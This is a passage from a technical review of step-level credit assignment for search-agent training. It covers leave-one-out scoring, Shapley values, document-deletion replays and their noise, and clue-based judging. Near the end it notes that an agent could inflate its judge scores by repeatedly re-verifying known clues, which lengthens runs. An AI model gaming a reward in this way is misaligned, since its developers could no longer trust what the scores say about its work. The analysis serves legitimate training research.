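The dead end gets nothing, as it should. Under IGPO it shared in the credit for the discovery that came after it.

### Scaling and the sign rule

Zhu and colleagues divide each score by the median size of the nonzero scores across all runs on the question, then use tanh to map the result to between −1 and 1. They then standardise these values within the group, as GRPO does with outcome scores.

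Subtracting the mean can change a score's sign or make a zero score positive or negative. In two of the paper's printed cases, removing the step made no difference, so the original score was zero, but standardising changed the zeros to +0.550 and −0.558. The method therefore keeps a standardised score only if it has the same sign as the original, and otherwise sets it to zero. Without this rule, the dead end in the Stellen run and all sixteen steps of the failed runs would each get −0.42.

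The rule also protects steps that helped less than average. If most searches in a group were useful, standardising alone would penalise the less useful ones, even though removing them would have made the answer less probable.

The method adds half of the resulting score to the run's ordinary GRPO advantage for the tokens the agent wrote in that step. The Stellen run has an outcome advantage of +2, so the dead-end step stays at +2 and the proceedings step rises to +3.07.

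Dividing by the median removes most of the information about how large the effects were. If all the falls in the Stellen run had been a hundred times smaller, the last column would look the same. IG-Search instead sets small scores to zero, and its threshold of 0.5 would discard every score in the table. The LOTAPO scaling keeps weak but real effects, at the risk of amplifying noise.

### Results

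Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 200 steps on questions from four datasets, with five runs per question. The agent searched a local index of the 2018 English Wikipedia, could make at most three searches, and got three passages from each. They tested the agent on seven question-answering datasets, three of which they hadn't used in training. On average, 32.6% of its answers exactly matched a reference answer, compared with 27.3% for IGPO and 26.3% for the best agent trained without step scores. Their agent scored higher than IGPO on all seven datasets.

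They also trained versions with and without the sign rule:

| Average exact match | Without the sign rule | With the sign rule |
|---|---|---|
| IGPO's before-and-after scores | 0.273 | 0.282 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 0.285 | 0.326 |

Switching to leave-one-out scores adds 0.012 by itself and the sign rule adds 0.009, but the two together add 0.053. The results for each dataset are all multiples of 0.002, which suggests 500 test questions per dataset. With that many questions, chance alone would produce differences of about 0.01 between two averages, so neither change is clearly useful on its own. The combined gain is too large to be explained by that kind of chance, although Zhu and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs.

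The two changes may work so much better together because leave-one-out scoring produces many small positive scores, which standardising then turns into penalties, leaving the rule more to correct. This would fit with Wu and colleagues' finding that halving the penalty on every intermediate step brought most of their improvement. If so, much of the gain would come from penalising less rather than from knowing which steps were good.

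Without the sign rule, leave-one-out scores raised the result on HotpotQA from 0.308 to 0.342 and also helped on two other datasets whose questions combine several facts. On a fourth such dataset, Bamboogle, the result fell from 0.252 to 0.200.

There is also some doubt about the baselines. Zhu and colleagues' own version of Search-R1, a widely used search agent trained without step scores, got 35.6% on Natural Questions and 26.8% on HotpotQA. LOTAPO, built on the same model, got 42.2% and 33.8%. But *CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) reports 41.3% and 34.9% for a publicly available Search-R1 agent also built on that model. The public agent had different training data and could make four searches, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, it suggests that some of LOTAPO's advantage may come from learning faster within 200 training steps, and that a longer or better-tuned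 run without step scores could close that part of the gap.

The scoring adds little time in this setting because the policy only has to read the shortened runs, without generating text or running searches. A training step took 198 seconds, compared with 196 for IGPO and 191 without step scores.

### Two pages with the same fact

In the Stellen run, the scores for steps 3 and 4 are far too low because their pages contain the same fact. The probability of "Ghent" only falls to 0.85 or 0.80 when one of them is removed, but it falls to 0.02 when both are. The four falls from removing single steps add up to 0.20, although the searches raised the probability by 0.88.

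This could discourage an agent from checking its findings. If the agent had stopped after step 3, removing the proceedings would have lowered the probability from 0.80 to 0.02, a fall of 0.78. Because it went on to find the newspaper, the fall is 0.05. The scaling hides this in the Stellen run, where the failed runs have only zeros. But in a group with several successful runs, the steps of a run that checked its findings would rank below those of the runs that didn't.

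The second copy can also come from the agent's own writing. If the agent begins step 4 by writing that the proceedings name Ghent and that it wants to confirm this, "Ghent" stays in the text after step 3 is removed.

Step 1 scores low even though it led the agent to the proceedings, because removing its page from the record doesn't undo the later searches that depended on it. Only restarting the run from step 1 would show whether the agent would have reached the proceedings without the name of the congress.

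*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao et al., 2026) measured how much duplicates matter when a model answers questions about long documents. It used questions for which a required fact appears in more than one place, such as a chart and a sentence that repeats its value. Four models kept 76% to 94% of their correct answers when only the place that the dataset lists as the evidence was masked, but only 20% to 53% when every known copy was masked. Between 41% and 56% of the answers therefore depended on the fact but not on the listed place.

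These figures come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, and from pages of one document rather than a series of searches. Duplicates affected about a fifth of the questions in one of the two datasets, and are probably more common in search runs because pages retrieved for the same question tend to overlap, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) also points out.

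One remedy is to find all the copies of a fact and remove them together. Yuan and colleagues did this automatically and closed 78% of the gap between masking one place and masking every known copy. In the Stellen run, this would show that steps 3 and 4 are worth 0.88 together, but not how to divide that value between them. Yuan and colleagues also stress that masking can't reveal which copy the model used.

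Duplicate evidence also weakens the penalty on a good step when the reference answer is wrong. Suppose the reference answer is "Bruges", and the full run gives it a probability of 0.005. Removing the proceedings might raise this only to 0.006, since the newspaper still points to Ghent, so the step scores only −0.18. But if all the scores in the group are that small, dividing by the median scales them back up. Training then pushes the agent away from good evidence, as with IGPO.

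Taking another route to the right answer carries no penalty, which is also true of IGPO.

### Dividing credit with the Shapley value

Game theorists have a standard way of dividing a joint result among the people who produced it, called the Shapley value. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, describe it in terms of players who join a group one after another. Each player adds something to the value of the group on joining, and how much depends on who is already there. A player's Shapley value is the average of these contributions over all possible orders of joining:

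φᵢ = average over all n! orders of [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)]

Here the players are steps, and v is the probability of the reference answer when the text contains only those steps. Take steps 3 and 4, with steps 1 and 2 always kept. The probability is 0.02 with neither, 0.80 with step 3 only, 0.85 with step 4 only and 0.90 with both. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Step 3 adds | Step 4 adds |
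|---|---|---|
| Step 3, then step 4 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Step 4, then step 3 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.415 | 0.465 |

The two shares add up to 0.88, the whole rise from 0.02 to 0.90. The newspaper gets the slightly larger share because it makes "Ghent" a little more probable on its own.

The three methods in the table differ in the order in which they add the steps when measuring each one's contribution. IGPO uses the order in which the steps happened, so its changes in probability are 0.78 and 0.10. Leave-one-out scoring always treats the step being scored as the last to join, which gives 0.05 and 0.10. The Shapley value averages over both orders.

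Leave-one-out scores can also be too high. If the agent had followed the reference route, it might have needed both the page that names Mara Velten and the page about her prize. Suppose the probability of "Ghent" is 0.90 with both pages and 0.02 with one or neither. Each page then gets a leave-one-out score of 0.88, for a total of 1.76, but a Shapley value of only 0.44. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tested this kind of case on an artificial system that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third. Their sum of 0.909 was close to the correct total of 0.91, while testing one step at a time overstated the total.

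Some evidence from language models suggests that Shapley values are worth the extra work. *SkillShapley* (2026) describes experiments on the written instructions that agents follow. Removing the blocks ranked highest by Shapley value damaged performance faster than removing those ranked highest by leave-one-out. However, these experiments tested instructions rather than searches, and instructions don't lead to one another the way pages do.

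It's less clear that the Shapley value is the right number for training. It ignores when a step happened, so the newspaper gets more than half the credit for a fact the agent already had. This is reasonable as a measure of how much evidence each page contains. But a second search for a known fact may not deserve 0.465 if the purpose is to teach an agent which search to make next. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) reduces the credit for redundant searches. The choice between the two methods depends on how much a developer values confirmation.

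The Shapley value doesn't solve the problem with step 1 either. Its combinations include runs that contain the proceedings but not the page that led to them, so that page still looks nearly worthless. The policy's probabilities may also be less reliable on these runs, because the agent oddly searches for a congress that nothing has mentioned.

### The cost of trying every combination

An exact calculation needs the probability for every subset of steps, and n steps have 2ⁿ subsets. That is 8 for three steps, 1,024 for ten and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Chandradevan and colleagues reduce this to 16 combinations by dividing a search agent's behaviour into four roles, such as writing queries and deciding when to stop. But their values describe what an agent learned in training and don't score individual steps.

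They also calculate interaction terms, which would be useful for steps. For steps 3 and 4 of the Stellen run, the term is

0.90 − 0.80 − 0.85 + 0.02 = −0.73

A negative value means that the two steps overlap. Removing every pair of steps from a hundred-step run would take 4,950 further calculations, which is feasible for occasional analysis. Removing pairs would still miss a fact that three steps share, because one copy would always remain.

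The usual way to approximate Shapley values is to sample. A program draws a random order, adds the steps one at a time, records what each contributes, and averages over many orders. Maleki and colleagues show that the number of orders needed for one step doesn't depend on how many steps there are:

m ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here r is the range of the step's possible contributions, ε is the acceptable error, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. If contributions vary between 0 and 1, an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738 orders. If a step can also lower the probability, the range doubles and the number rises to 2,952. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) gives a similar bound that holds for all items at once. For a hundred steps, it requires 6,636 orders, or roughly 660,000 readings of partial runs, compared with 101 readings for leave-one-out scoring.

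These are worst-case guarantees, and far fewer orders may be enough in practice. But an error of 0.05 is too large to be useful here, because if a hundred steps share a rise of 0.88, the average share is less than 0.01. Reducing the error to a tenth of that size takes a hundred times as many orders.

Assuming a simple form for v makes exact Shapley values much easier to compute. *MaxShapley* (2025) has a language model score how well each source supports each point of an answer, and counts only the highest-scoring source for each point. With scores of 0.78 for the proceedings and 0.83 for the newspaper, the shares are 0.39 and 0.44, not far from the values above. This method leaves out the extra confidence that comes from having two sources.

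Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, train agents with sampled Shapley values, but in small artificial environments without language models or searches. They also replace actions and simulate what happens next, instead of deleting text. In a task where the agent has to make up to 25 correct choices in a row, their method was the only one that still worked well when more than ten were needed. It still got worse as the chain grew, because random replacements almost always break the chain somewhere, so most simulated runs earn nothing. A search run in which every page leads to the next might have the same problem, but we can infer little else about search agents from these results.

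### From three searches to a hundred

Zhu and colleagues list several limits of their study, including its short runs, local index, single model size and need for a reference answer. They also say their score isn't an established causal effect and doesn't account for interactions between steps.

The experiment suggests that a policy's own probabilities can help sort a handful of searches well enough to improve training. A limit of three searches leaves little room for duplicates, and most questions that need two or three facts leave few searches to spare. Exact Shapley values would also be practical to compute at this length, since they need eight versions of a run, compared with four for leave-one-out scoring.

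With a hundred searches, an agent has many more chances to find the same fact again or repeat it in its own reasoning. Removing one step might then usually change almost nothing, even if that step was useful. Dividing by the median would magnify the remaining differences, including noise. The sign rule couldn't help because it only compares a score with its own unscaled version.

Removing one step at a time would also take much more computation on longer runs. A run with more steps produces more shortened runs, and each of those is longer, so the amount of text to read grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Going from 3 searches to 100 would multiply it by more than 800. Zhu and colleagues limited the whole text to 4,096 tokens and each search result to 500, so the results of 100 searches could reach 50,000 tokens, about twelve times the limit for the whole text.

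## Deleting a document and running the search again

In a replay, a program deletes a page from the search results before the agent reads them, and the agent continues from there, choosing its own searches. Removing the page from a finished run would leave the later searches in place. If the agent fails or takes longer in the replay, that suggests it needed the page.

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) did this for the documents that a search agent read while answering 1,000 HotpotQA questions. They wanted to know how many were bridge documents, like the page that names the congress in step 1 of the Stellen run.

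### The experiment

The agent is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which can search a stored copy of Wikipedia up to four times. Each search finds 50 paragraphs by matching keywords. A second model reranks them, and the agent reads the top ten, leaving out any it has already seen.

The researchers then delete one of these paragraphs, give the agent the rest, and let it continue. Everything before the deletion comes from the record of the original run. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always picks its most probable next token. In principle, the two runs differ only because of the deletion.

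Two features of the design probably make documents look less necessary than they are. The deletion applies to only one step, so a later search may bring the paragraph back. The researchers also kept only questions whose text, used as a keyword search, returns all the relevant articles in the first 50 results. An agent that loses one lead there has a good chance of finding another.

### Two measures of usefulness

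The first measure is static. A reader model answers the question using one document, with no history and no other pages. The document's usefulness is the F1 of this answer minus the F1 of the answer the same model gives without any document.

The second measure compares the original run with the replay. It combines three changes, each of which is positive if the document helped:

- **Answer:** the F1 of the original answer minus the F1 of the replayed one.
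- **Next query:** how well the agent's next search ranked the reference documents in the original run, minus the same figure for the replay. Reference documents are the paragraphs that HotpotQA stores as evidence for the answer. The ranking score is 1 if they are all at the top and 0 if none is in the first ten.
- **Effort:** the number of steps in the replay minus the number in the original run.

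These changes have different ranges. In the data, the first two ran from −1 to 1 and the third from −2 to 3. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rescale each to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting its minimum and dividing by its range, and add up the results. A document that changes nothing has a raw value of zero on all three, so its total is

(0 + 1)/2 + (0 + 1)/2 + (0 + 2)/5 = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4

Anything above 1.4 means that the document helped on balance, and anything below means that the agent did better without it. The number itself comes from the extremes in this dataset. If one deletion had saved three steps instead of two, the point of no effect would be 1.5. The formula is easier to read with the constant moved to the other side:

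total − 1.4 = answer change / 2 + next-query change / 2 + effort change / 5

### What the replays found

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues collected 23,322 observations, each covering one document at one step. They left out runs that finished in a single step, which have no later steps to affect.

| | Run did worse without it (above 1.4) | No difference, or run did better (1.4 or below) |
|---|---|---|
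| Helped the isolated reader | 262 (1.1%) | 508 (2.2%) |
| Didn't help the isolated reader | 8,331 (35.7%) | 14,221 (61.0%) |

They call the 35.7% bridge documents. The rank correlation between the two measures is −0.026, which means that the orders in which they put the documents are almost unrelated. If this is right, a search engine tuned to return pages that answer the question by themselves won't necessarily return the pages an agent needs.

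The static measure hardly varies, as the researchers point out. Only 3.3% of observations have a positive score, partly because the reader nearly always fails. The reader's F1 averages 0.017 with a document and 0.012 without. Almost everything that scores above 1.4 in replay therefore counts as a "bridge document". If the two measures were independent, 35.6% of observations would be bridge documents, so the reported 35.7% adds no evidence beyond the correlation.

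To get a static measure that varies more, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues replaced the reader with two relevance scores, one from the keyword search and one from the reranking model. They counted a document as high or low in relevance only if both scores agreed, which excluded 59% of observations. Of the remaining 9,600, 27.2% were low in relevance but useful in replay. They regard this as the stronger evidence, but the share is again close to what chance would produce. In this subset, 72.9% of documents have low relevance and 37.1% are useful in replay, so 27.0% would be both if the two were independent.

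This conclusion depends on whether the two measures really are independent, and they seem almost too independent in the table. Of the documents that helped the isolated reader, 34.0% also helped the run, compared with 36.9% of those that didn't. One would expect a page from which a reader can answer the question to matter at least slightly more often than other pages. Duplicates could explain part of the missing correlation, since losing one copy of a fact does little harm, but noise in the replays would also push the correlation towards zero.

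### The sixth governor of Hawaii

One question asks for the party of Hawaii's sixth governor, described as having passed bills to help with global warming. The agent's first search returns a passage saying that Linda Lingle was the sixth governor, from 2002 to 2010. The passage mentions neither her party nor any bills, so it's useless to the isolated reader. But the agent uses her name in its next query, which finds the party. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that without the passage the agent would never learn whose party to look up.

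This clearly illustrates a bridge document, though the paper gives no replay score for it. The paper later uses the same question to illustrate redundant evidence. In that example, the agent reads at step 1 that Lingle was the first Republican governor since 1962. If the same search returned both passages, deleting the first wouldn't have hidden her name.

The researchers also tested whether bridge documents work by supplying names for the next query. They extracted the entities (people, places, organisations and so on) from the search results and checked whether the agent's next query included their full titles. It did for 6.1% of the entities that appeared in a reference document and were relatively more common there than in the other results, compared with 1.5% of the entities found only in other documents.

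The comparison covers 227,139 observations, and the fourfold difference is far too large to be chance. But it may arise because the test, as described, counts entities that earlier queries already contained, even though the definition of bridge evidence excludes them. "Hawaii", for example, is likely to appear in the reference documents and in every query the agent writes, simply because it is in the question. Counting only new entities would be a better test.

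The test also doesn't connect the names to the documents that mattered in replay. At a stricter cutoff of 1.6, only 3.2% of the entities in bridge documents appeared in the next query, compared with 4.5% in documents that were useless on both measures. The researchers attribute this to the many generic names in bridge documents, which dilute the average. But even among distinctive names, the figure was lower for bridge documents (5.1%) than for documents useful on both measures (6.2%). They call this part of the result inconclusive.

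### How much would change if nothing were deleted?

The obvious control is to replay each run without deleting anything. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report no such replay, so we can't tell how many of the documents above 1.4 would have been above it even with nothing deleted. They acknowledge that a model's output can vary even at a temperature of zero, but they don't expect this to affect results based on tens of thousands of observations.

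A large sample makes random errors cancel out in an average, but not in a count of documents above a threshold. If replay noise improves runs as often as it harms them, about half of the useless documents it affects will end up above the threshold of 1.4, no matter how many there are.

In the published results, the change in the final answer's F1 after a deletion has a standard deviation of 0.41. Since no single change can be larger than 1, F1 must have changed after at least 17% of deletions. Yet the average change is −0.02, which means that answers were very slightly better after a deletion. The next query also improved slightly, by 0.05, while runs became 0.13 steps longer. Some answers may have improved because the deleted page was misleading. But rerunning an unstable agent would also produce gains and losses that nearly cancel.

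Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured this kind of instability in the same model on grade-school mathematics. At tokens where the model had a close second choice, the experiment compared what happened after the chosen token with what happened after the alternative, then repeated the measurement. When the continuations always used the most probable token, feeding the recorded text back into the model switched 40.2% of the estimates between positive, negative and zero. An identical repeat from the model's saved internal state switched 13.8%.

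These percentages leave out all the cases in which every estimate was zero, and the tokens were already close calls, so the percentages don't apply to whole searches. But they show that a temperature of zero isn't enough to make repeated runs identical. The results differ because servers process many requests together, and the grouping slightly changes the rounding in the model's arithmetic. All the differences disappeared with software that makes the arithmetic independent of the grouping. Matteson also found that the errors roughly cancelled in averages but changed which tokens passed a threshold.

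*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites another measurement, in which 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. The paper recommends never reporting an effect smaller than the variation between unchanged replays. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which compares 60,000 runs of coding agents, setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation between repeated evaluations.

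Canale and Soulis (2026) build a control into *ReplayRCA*, which tests whether one model can repair another's failed run by replacing a single action. The runs take place in a simulated back office of an online shop. They replay both the repair and the original action five times from the same step, and score the repair by the difference between the two success rates. The benchmark included only failures that rarely recovered when replayed from an early step. Even so, replaying the original action from a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the control, a useless repair would have been credited with those successes.

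A second control would replace the document with an irrelevant one, as in IG-Search. Deleting a document shortens the text and may renumber the documents after it, which matters for an agent that cites its sources by number. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) avoids renumbering by giving each document a permanent identifier. The replacement should come from another question. When Liang and colleagues used the lowest-ranked results for the same query as their baseline, the trained agent answered 41.4% of questions correctly, compared with 43.0% when the baseline was random pages, apparently because the low-ranked results still overlapped with the good ones.

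### Weights, run length and reference documents

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues give the three changes equal weight after rescaling, because tuning the weights to get the result they wanted would have been circular. Equal weights are still a choice, and with them, one extra step counts for 0.2 and a completely lost answer counts for 0.5. A document can therefore count as a bridge document even if the agent needs only one more search to reach the same correct answer without it.

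The next-query change can also cancel out the loss of the answer. In the Stellen run, step 1's page leads the agent to search for the congress proceedings, which aren't on the reference route. Suppose that without this page the agent searches for the designer and gets all the reference documents at the top, but misreads them and answers "Antwerp". The answer change is +1 and the next-query change is −1. If the number of steps stays the same, the total is exactly 1.4, and the page that the original success depended on counts as having no effect. An agent that finds its own route can lose credit this way even when its answer is right.

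The answer change alone doesn't have this problem, and it also does little harm when the reference answer is wrong. If the stored answer is "Bruges" and the agent answers "Ghent" in both the original run and the replay, both runs score zero, so the page gets neither credit nor blame. The page would look harmful only if deleting it happened to make the agent answer "Bruges".

The length of the run is also a confound, because the number of steps in the replay is part of the score. Four steps is the maximum, so a four-step replay can't be shorter than the original, and its effort change can never be negative. The share of bridge documents rises from 22.3% when the replay took two steps to 41.6% when it took four, but the researchers calculate that this confound more than accounts for the rise. They draw no conclusion from the trend about whether harder questions depend more on bridge documents.

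The same limit affects individual documents. If the original run already took the maximum of four steps, the replay can't be longer, so the deleted page can't get credit for saving steps. If the original run was unusually short by luck, a replay will tend to be longer whatever the researchers delete.

These results all come from one small agent with one set of instructions. A larger model might be able to say who governed Hawaii without searching. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that their score applies to a particular agent and document together.

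### Repeating each replay

When an agent's behaviour is partly random, one replay shows only one of many possible outcomes. *Causal Agent Replay*, the software by Shah that also estimates Shapley values, therefore repeats each intervention K times and reports an interval. Its basic operation restores the run to a chosen step without changing the record, has the same model choose its action again, and lets the run continue to the end. Shah calculates how often the result is bad and how much this differs from the original run. The program can also replace a search result or an action, or switch to a different model.

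Having the agent choose again tests what difference its decision made, compared with what it typically does at that point. This is slightly different from deleting a document, which tests what the agent would do without a page it found.

Choosing again at one step also reruns every later step. Suppose a failed Stellen run finds the proceedings at step 3, misreads them at step 4 and answers "Antwerp". Restarting from step 1 will often lead to the right answer, but only because the agent gets another chance to read the proceedings correctly. Step 1 then appears to have caused the failure. Shah therefore blames the *last* step at which the interval for the effect of choosing again excludes zero, which would be step 4 in this run. If K, the number of replays, is too small, the interval for step 4 might include zero, and the blame would move to an earlier step.

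Shah tested the method on small artificial systems where the cause was known. In one, the middle of three steps decided the result, and the method identified that step. The tools were simulated, so the tests don't show how well the method would work with a real search engine.

### How many replays it takes

Suppose we replay the Stellen run ten times from step 1 with its page in place and ten times without it. The agent answers "Ghent" in nine of the first ten and three of the second. The difference is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and its standard error is

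√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 10) = √0.03 ≈ 0.17

The usual 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.26 to 0.94. This formula is unreliable with so few replays. Wilson intervals, which Shah uses for single proportions, work better in small samples, and combining the two Wilson intervals gives 0.17 to 0.81. The page almost certainly matters, but its effect could be small or large.

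Still, this is more than the earlier methods showed. They gave the page only 0.01 and 0.05 because they don't count the search it made possible.

A single replay of each version would often miss even this large effect. If the true success rates are 0.9 with the page and 0.3 without it, the agent succeeds only with the page in 63% of pairs of replays. Both replays have the same result in 34% of pairs, and the page looks harmful in 3%. A page with no effect would look helpful in 9% of pairs if the agent succeeds 90% of the time, and in 25% if it succeeds half the time.

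Smaller effects take many more replays. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

replays, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time with the page:

| Success rate without the page | Fall | Replays of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 points | 7 |
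| 70% | 20 points | 59 |
| 80% | 10 points | 197 |
| 85% | 5 points | 683 |
| 89% | 1 point | about 14,750 |

A run with four searches and ten paragraphs per search has 40 documents to delete. Finding all the ones worth 10 points would take 40 × 197 replays with a deletion and 4 × 197 without one, since documents from the same search can share a control. The total is about 8,700 replays. Even if none of the 40 documents had any effect, on average two would look significant by chance.

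### Step effects in coding agents

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, tried to measure such effects in a setting where replay is unusually reliable. Their agent reads a description of a software problem and searches the program's files for the ones that need changing. The files don't change between replays, and when the researchers repeated 100 actions three times each, each action gave the same output every time.

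The researchers prove that a step's effect is identifiable in this setting, meaning that enough data would reveal it. If the record contains everything the model has seen, its next action depends only on that record and the random draw that selects each token. Replaying from the same point therefore works like a randomised experiment, and comparing what happens after different actions gives their causal effects. This comparison fails if the agent always takes the same action, as it did at five of the ten points they checked. They then have to insert a different action, actually carry it out, and continue from its result.

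For each selected point, they replayed the rest of the run eight times and averaged the share of the correct files that the agent named. The contribution of a stretch of the run is the average after it minus the average before it. They estimated 190 such effects in 38 tasks, using 1,901 replays over 12.7 hours. Only 5.3% were significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce, and none were significant after correcting for the number of tests.

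The steps may still have had effects, because eight replays can reveal only very large ones. If each replay were scored only as a success or a failure, even a fall from eight successes to four wouldn't be significant by the usual exact test. If only one of the 190 effects were real, the step would have to turn eight successes into none to stay significant after the correction. The share of correct files is a finer measure, but in half of the stretches it didn't vary between replays. The tasks were also fairly easy. The agent found all the necessary files 94% of the time over the full set of 499, which leaves little room for a step to improve the result.

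He and colleagues doubt that more replays would solve the problem. The task explained 64% of the differences in how much the results varied, compared with 20% when they shuffled the data. The position of the step and the tool it used explained almost nothing. This shows where the randomness is, but it doesn't limit how large a step's effect can be. More replays would still reduce the error. The practical objection is that, at their rate of one replay every 24 seconds, the 8,700 replays for the Stellen run would take about 58 hours.

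Training may not need such precise estimates. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) trains coding agents with scores from replays and tests this method by deliberately replacing some replayed outputs with results from other reruns. Performance fell only gradually, and averaging two alternative continuations instead of using one recovered 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. The evidence is limited because each version was trained only once and the added noise was roughly symmetrical. But the result fits Wu and colleagues' suspicion that fairly noisy scores are good enough for training, even when they are too noisy to explain a particular run.

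### Replay on the live web

A stored copy of Wikipedia always returns the same results for the same query. On the live web, pages change or disappear and search engines reorder their results. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that websites may block automated visitors and that the correct answer may itself change. Some questions in BrowseComp, a collection of difficult web-search problems, became unanswerable because their original sources had disappeared. *UniACE* (2026) used agents to search for replacements.

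*VistaHop* (2026) records the search provider, the time, the queries and the ranked results, which is enough to reproduce a search the agent has already made. But after a page is deleted, the agent may write a new, unrecorded query, and that query is what shows whether the deleted page was a bridge.

*CITECHOICE* (2026) describes the most controlled kind of replay. It switches off live search, changes only the order or wording of pages in a recorded conversation, and checks before each of 452 trials that nothing else has changed. This can show how a page's presentation affects which sources the model cites, but not where the agent would have searched next.

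A fixed collection of pages also allows new queries. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) provides one for BrowseComp, containing supporting documents that people have checked and other documents chosen to mislead. The agent can search freely and get repeatable results, but it can only follow routes to the answer that exist in the collection. If the collection lacks the Arden Congress proceedings, deleting step 1's page would appear to make no difference, because the search it led to would have failed anyway.

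Another option is a search service that leaves out anything published after a cutoff date. *OWE-Bench* (2026) reports tests of such a service, in which 3 of 300 searches for research papers returned material that was too recent or had no clear date. The service also slightly favoured papers that became prominent later, about as much as live search does, so it didn't restore the ranking from the cutoff date.

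If an experiment has to use the live web, replays with and without the page should alternate, so that changes on the web affect both equally. Suppose instead that all the replays with step 1's page run on Monday and all those without it run on Wednesday. If the congress takes its proceedings offline on Tuesday, the success rate will be lower on Wednesday even if step 1's page didn't matter, and the page will wrongly look useful. A program would also have to block the deleted page, along with any copies on other sites, for the rest of the replay.

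## Working back from the answer to a list of clues

Replays take a lot of compute because a program has to restart the agent many times to find out whether one page mattered. It takes less compute to work out in advance which facts the agent needs and give a step credit when it finds one. *ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for both tasks. One model starts from the question and the reference answer and searches the web for the facts, or clues, that connect them. A judge model then scores every step of every run against the list of clues.

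### Recovering the clues

Lu and colleagues train an agent on BrowseComp-style questions, which describe something indirectly through several conditions. Runs can take up to 200 steps. The model that recovers the clues can search and open pages like the agent, but its prompt contains the answer and the instruction "Reconstruct cite-backed steps that prove the answer is correct". This is much easier than answering the question because the model can look up the answer by name and check how it meets each condition.

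In the example, the question has four conditions and the answer is CeraVe, a skincare brand. The model recovers six clues, including ceramides (the ingredient with clinical support), L'Oréal (the company that bought the brand), and Eugène Schueller (L'Oréal's founder, who graduated in 1904).

A list of clues can give credit for bridge documents. A page about Schueller's graduation might not raise the probability of "CeraVe", so IGPO could score it near zero. But the graduation is on the list, so the step that finds it gets credit immediately.

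The clues cover only the route that the model reconstructs. Lu and colleagues assume that the question and its answer define a single valid evidence path, but the Stellen run reaches Ghent without the designer's name, so some of its useful steps might match no clue.

### Scoring the steps

Each step starts with a score of 1.0, and the judge adds or subtracts points:

| What the step does | Change |
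|---|---|
| Finds or verifies a correct clue | +0.8 |
| Rules out a wrong candidate | +0.4 |
| Wrongly dismisses a correct clue | −0.8 |
| Submits the correct final answer | +1.0 |
| Submits a wrong final answer | −1.0 |

The same change can apply several times if a step affects several clues. Totals below 0 become 0, and totals above 2 become 2.

Four steps from a failed run on the CeraVe question show how this works. The last column gives each step's weight in supervised training.

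| Step | What the agent does | Calculation | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Finds ceramides and connects them with CeraVe | 1.0 + 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.66 |
| 35 | Verifies L'Oréal's purchase and Schueller's graduation | 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, reduced to the maximum | 2.0 | 1.76 |
| 56 | Abandons the evidence for CeraVe and returns to a wrong candidate | 1.0 − 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.34 |
| 64 | Submits a wrong answer | 1.0 − 1.0 | 0 | 0.24 |

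An outcome score would rate all four steps equally bad. The clue scores show that the failure happened at step 56, when the agent dropped good evidence it already had.

The judge reads one step at a time, including the agent's reasoning, its search or page request, and the result. According to the paper's method description, the judge also gets the question and the clues, but the printed prompt includes the reference answer at every step too. Lu and colleagues didn't test a judge with the answer but no clues, so we can't tell how much the clues contribute.

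The rubric also has no deduction for redundant searches, although Lu and colleagues say that their method suppresses them. A redundant search keeps its 1.0, and may score 1.8 if it verifies a clue the agent had already found. Since the judge scores each step separately, it may treat the old clue as new. An agent could therefore get a high score each time it looked up L'Oréal's purchase of CeraVe. Training with these scores produced longer runs than ordinary GRPO. Lu and colleagues interpret this as better exploration, but repeated checking would also make runs longer.

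### Training with the scores

In supervised training, a model learns to imitate recorded runs. Lu and colleagues used 8,500 runs, of which 3,000 had ended in a wrong answer, and weighted each step according to its score r:

weight = 2 / (1 + e^(−2(r − 1)))

A neutral step gets a weight of 1. The weight is never negative, so the model still learns to imitate the wrong answer at step 64, but at about a quarter of the normal strength.

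They then trained the model further with GRPO, using 1,000 questions and eight runs per question. They standardised the step scores within each group and passed credit back to earlier steps as in IGPO, but with a discount γ of 0.25 instead of 1. A step gets a quarter of the next step's standardised score, a sixteenth of the one after that, and so on.

There is no separate outcome score. The final answer affects only the score of the step that submits it, and the discount quickly shrinks its influence on earlier steps. In the CeraVe run, the wrong answer comes 42 steps after the agent found ceramides, so it has practically no effect on that step. This keeps good steps from being penalized for later mistakes, but it also means that if the judge is wrong about an early step, almost nothing else in the training signal, including the outcome, will correct the error.

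The trained agent, built on the 4B model Qwen3.5, did better with step scores in nine of ten comparisons:

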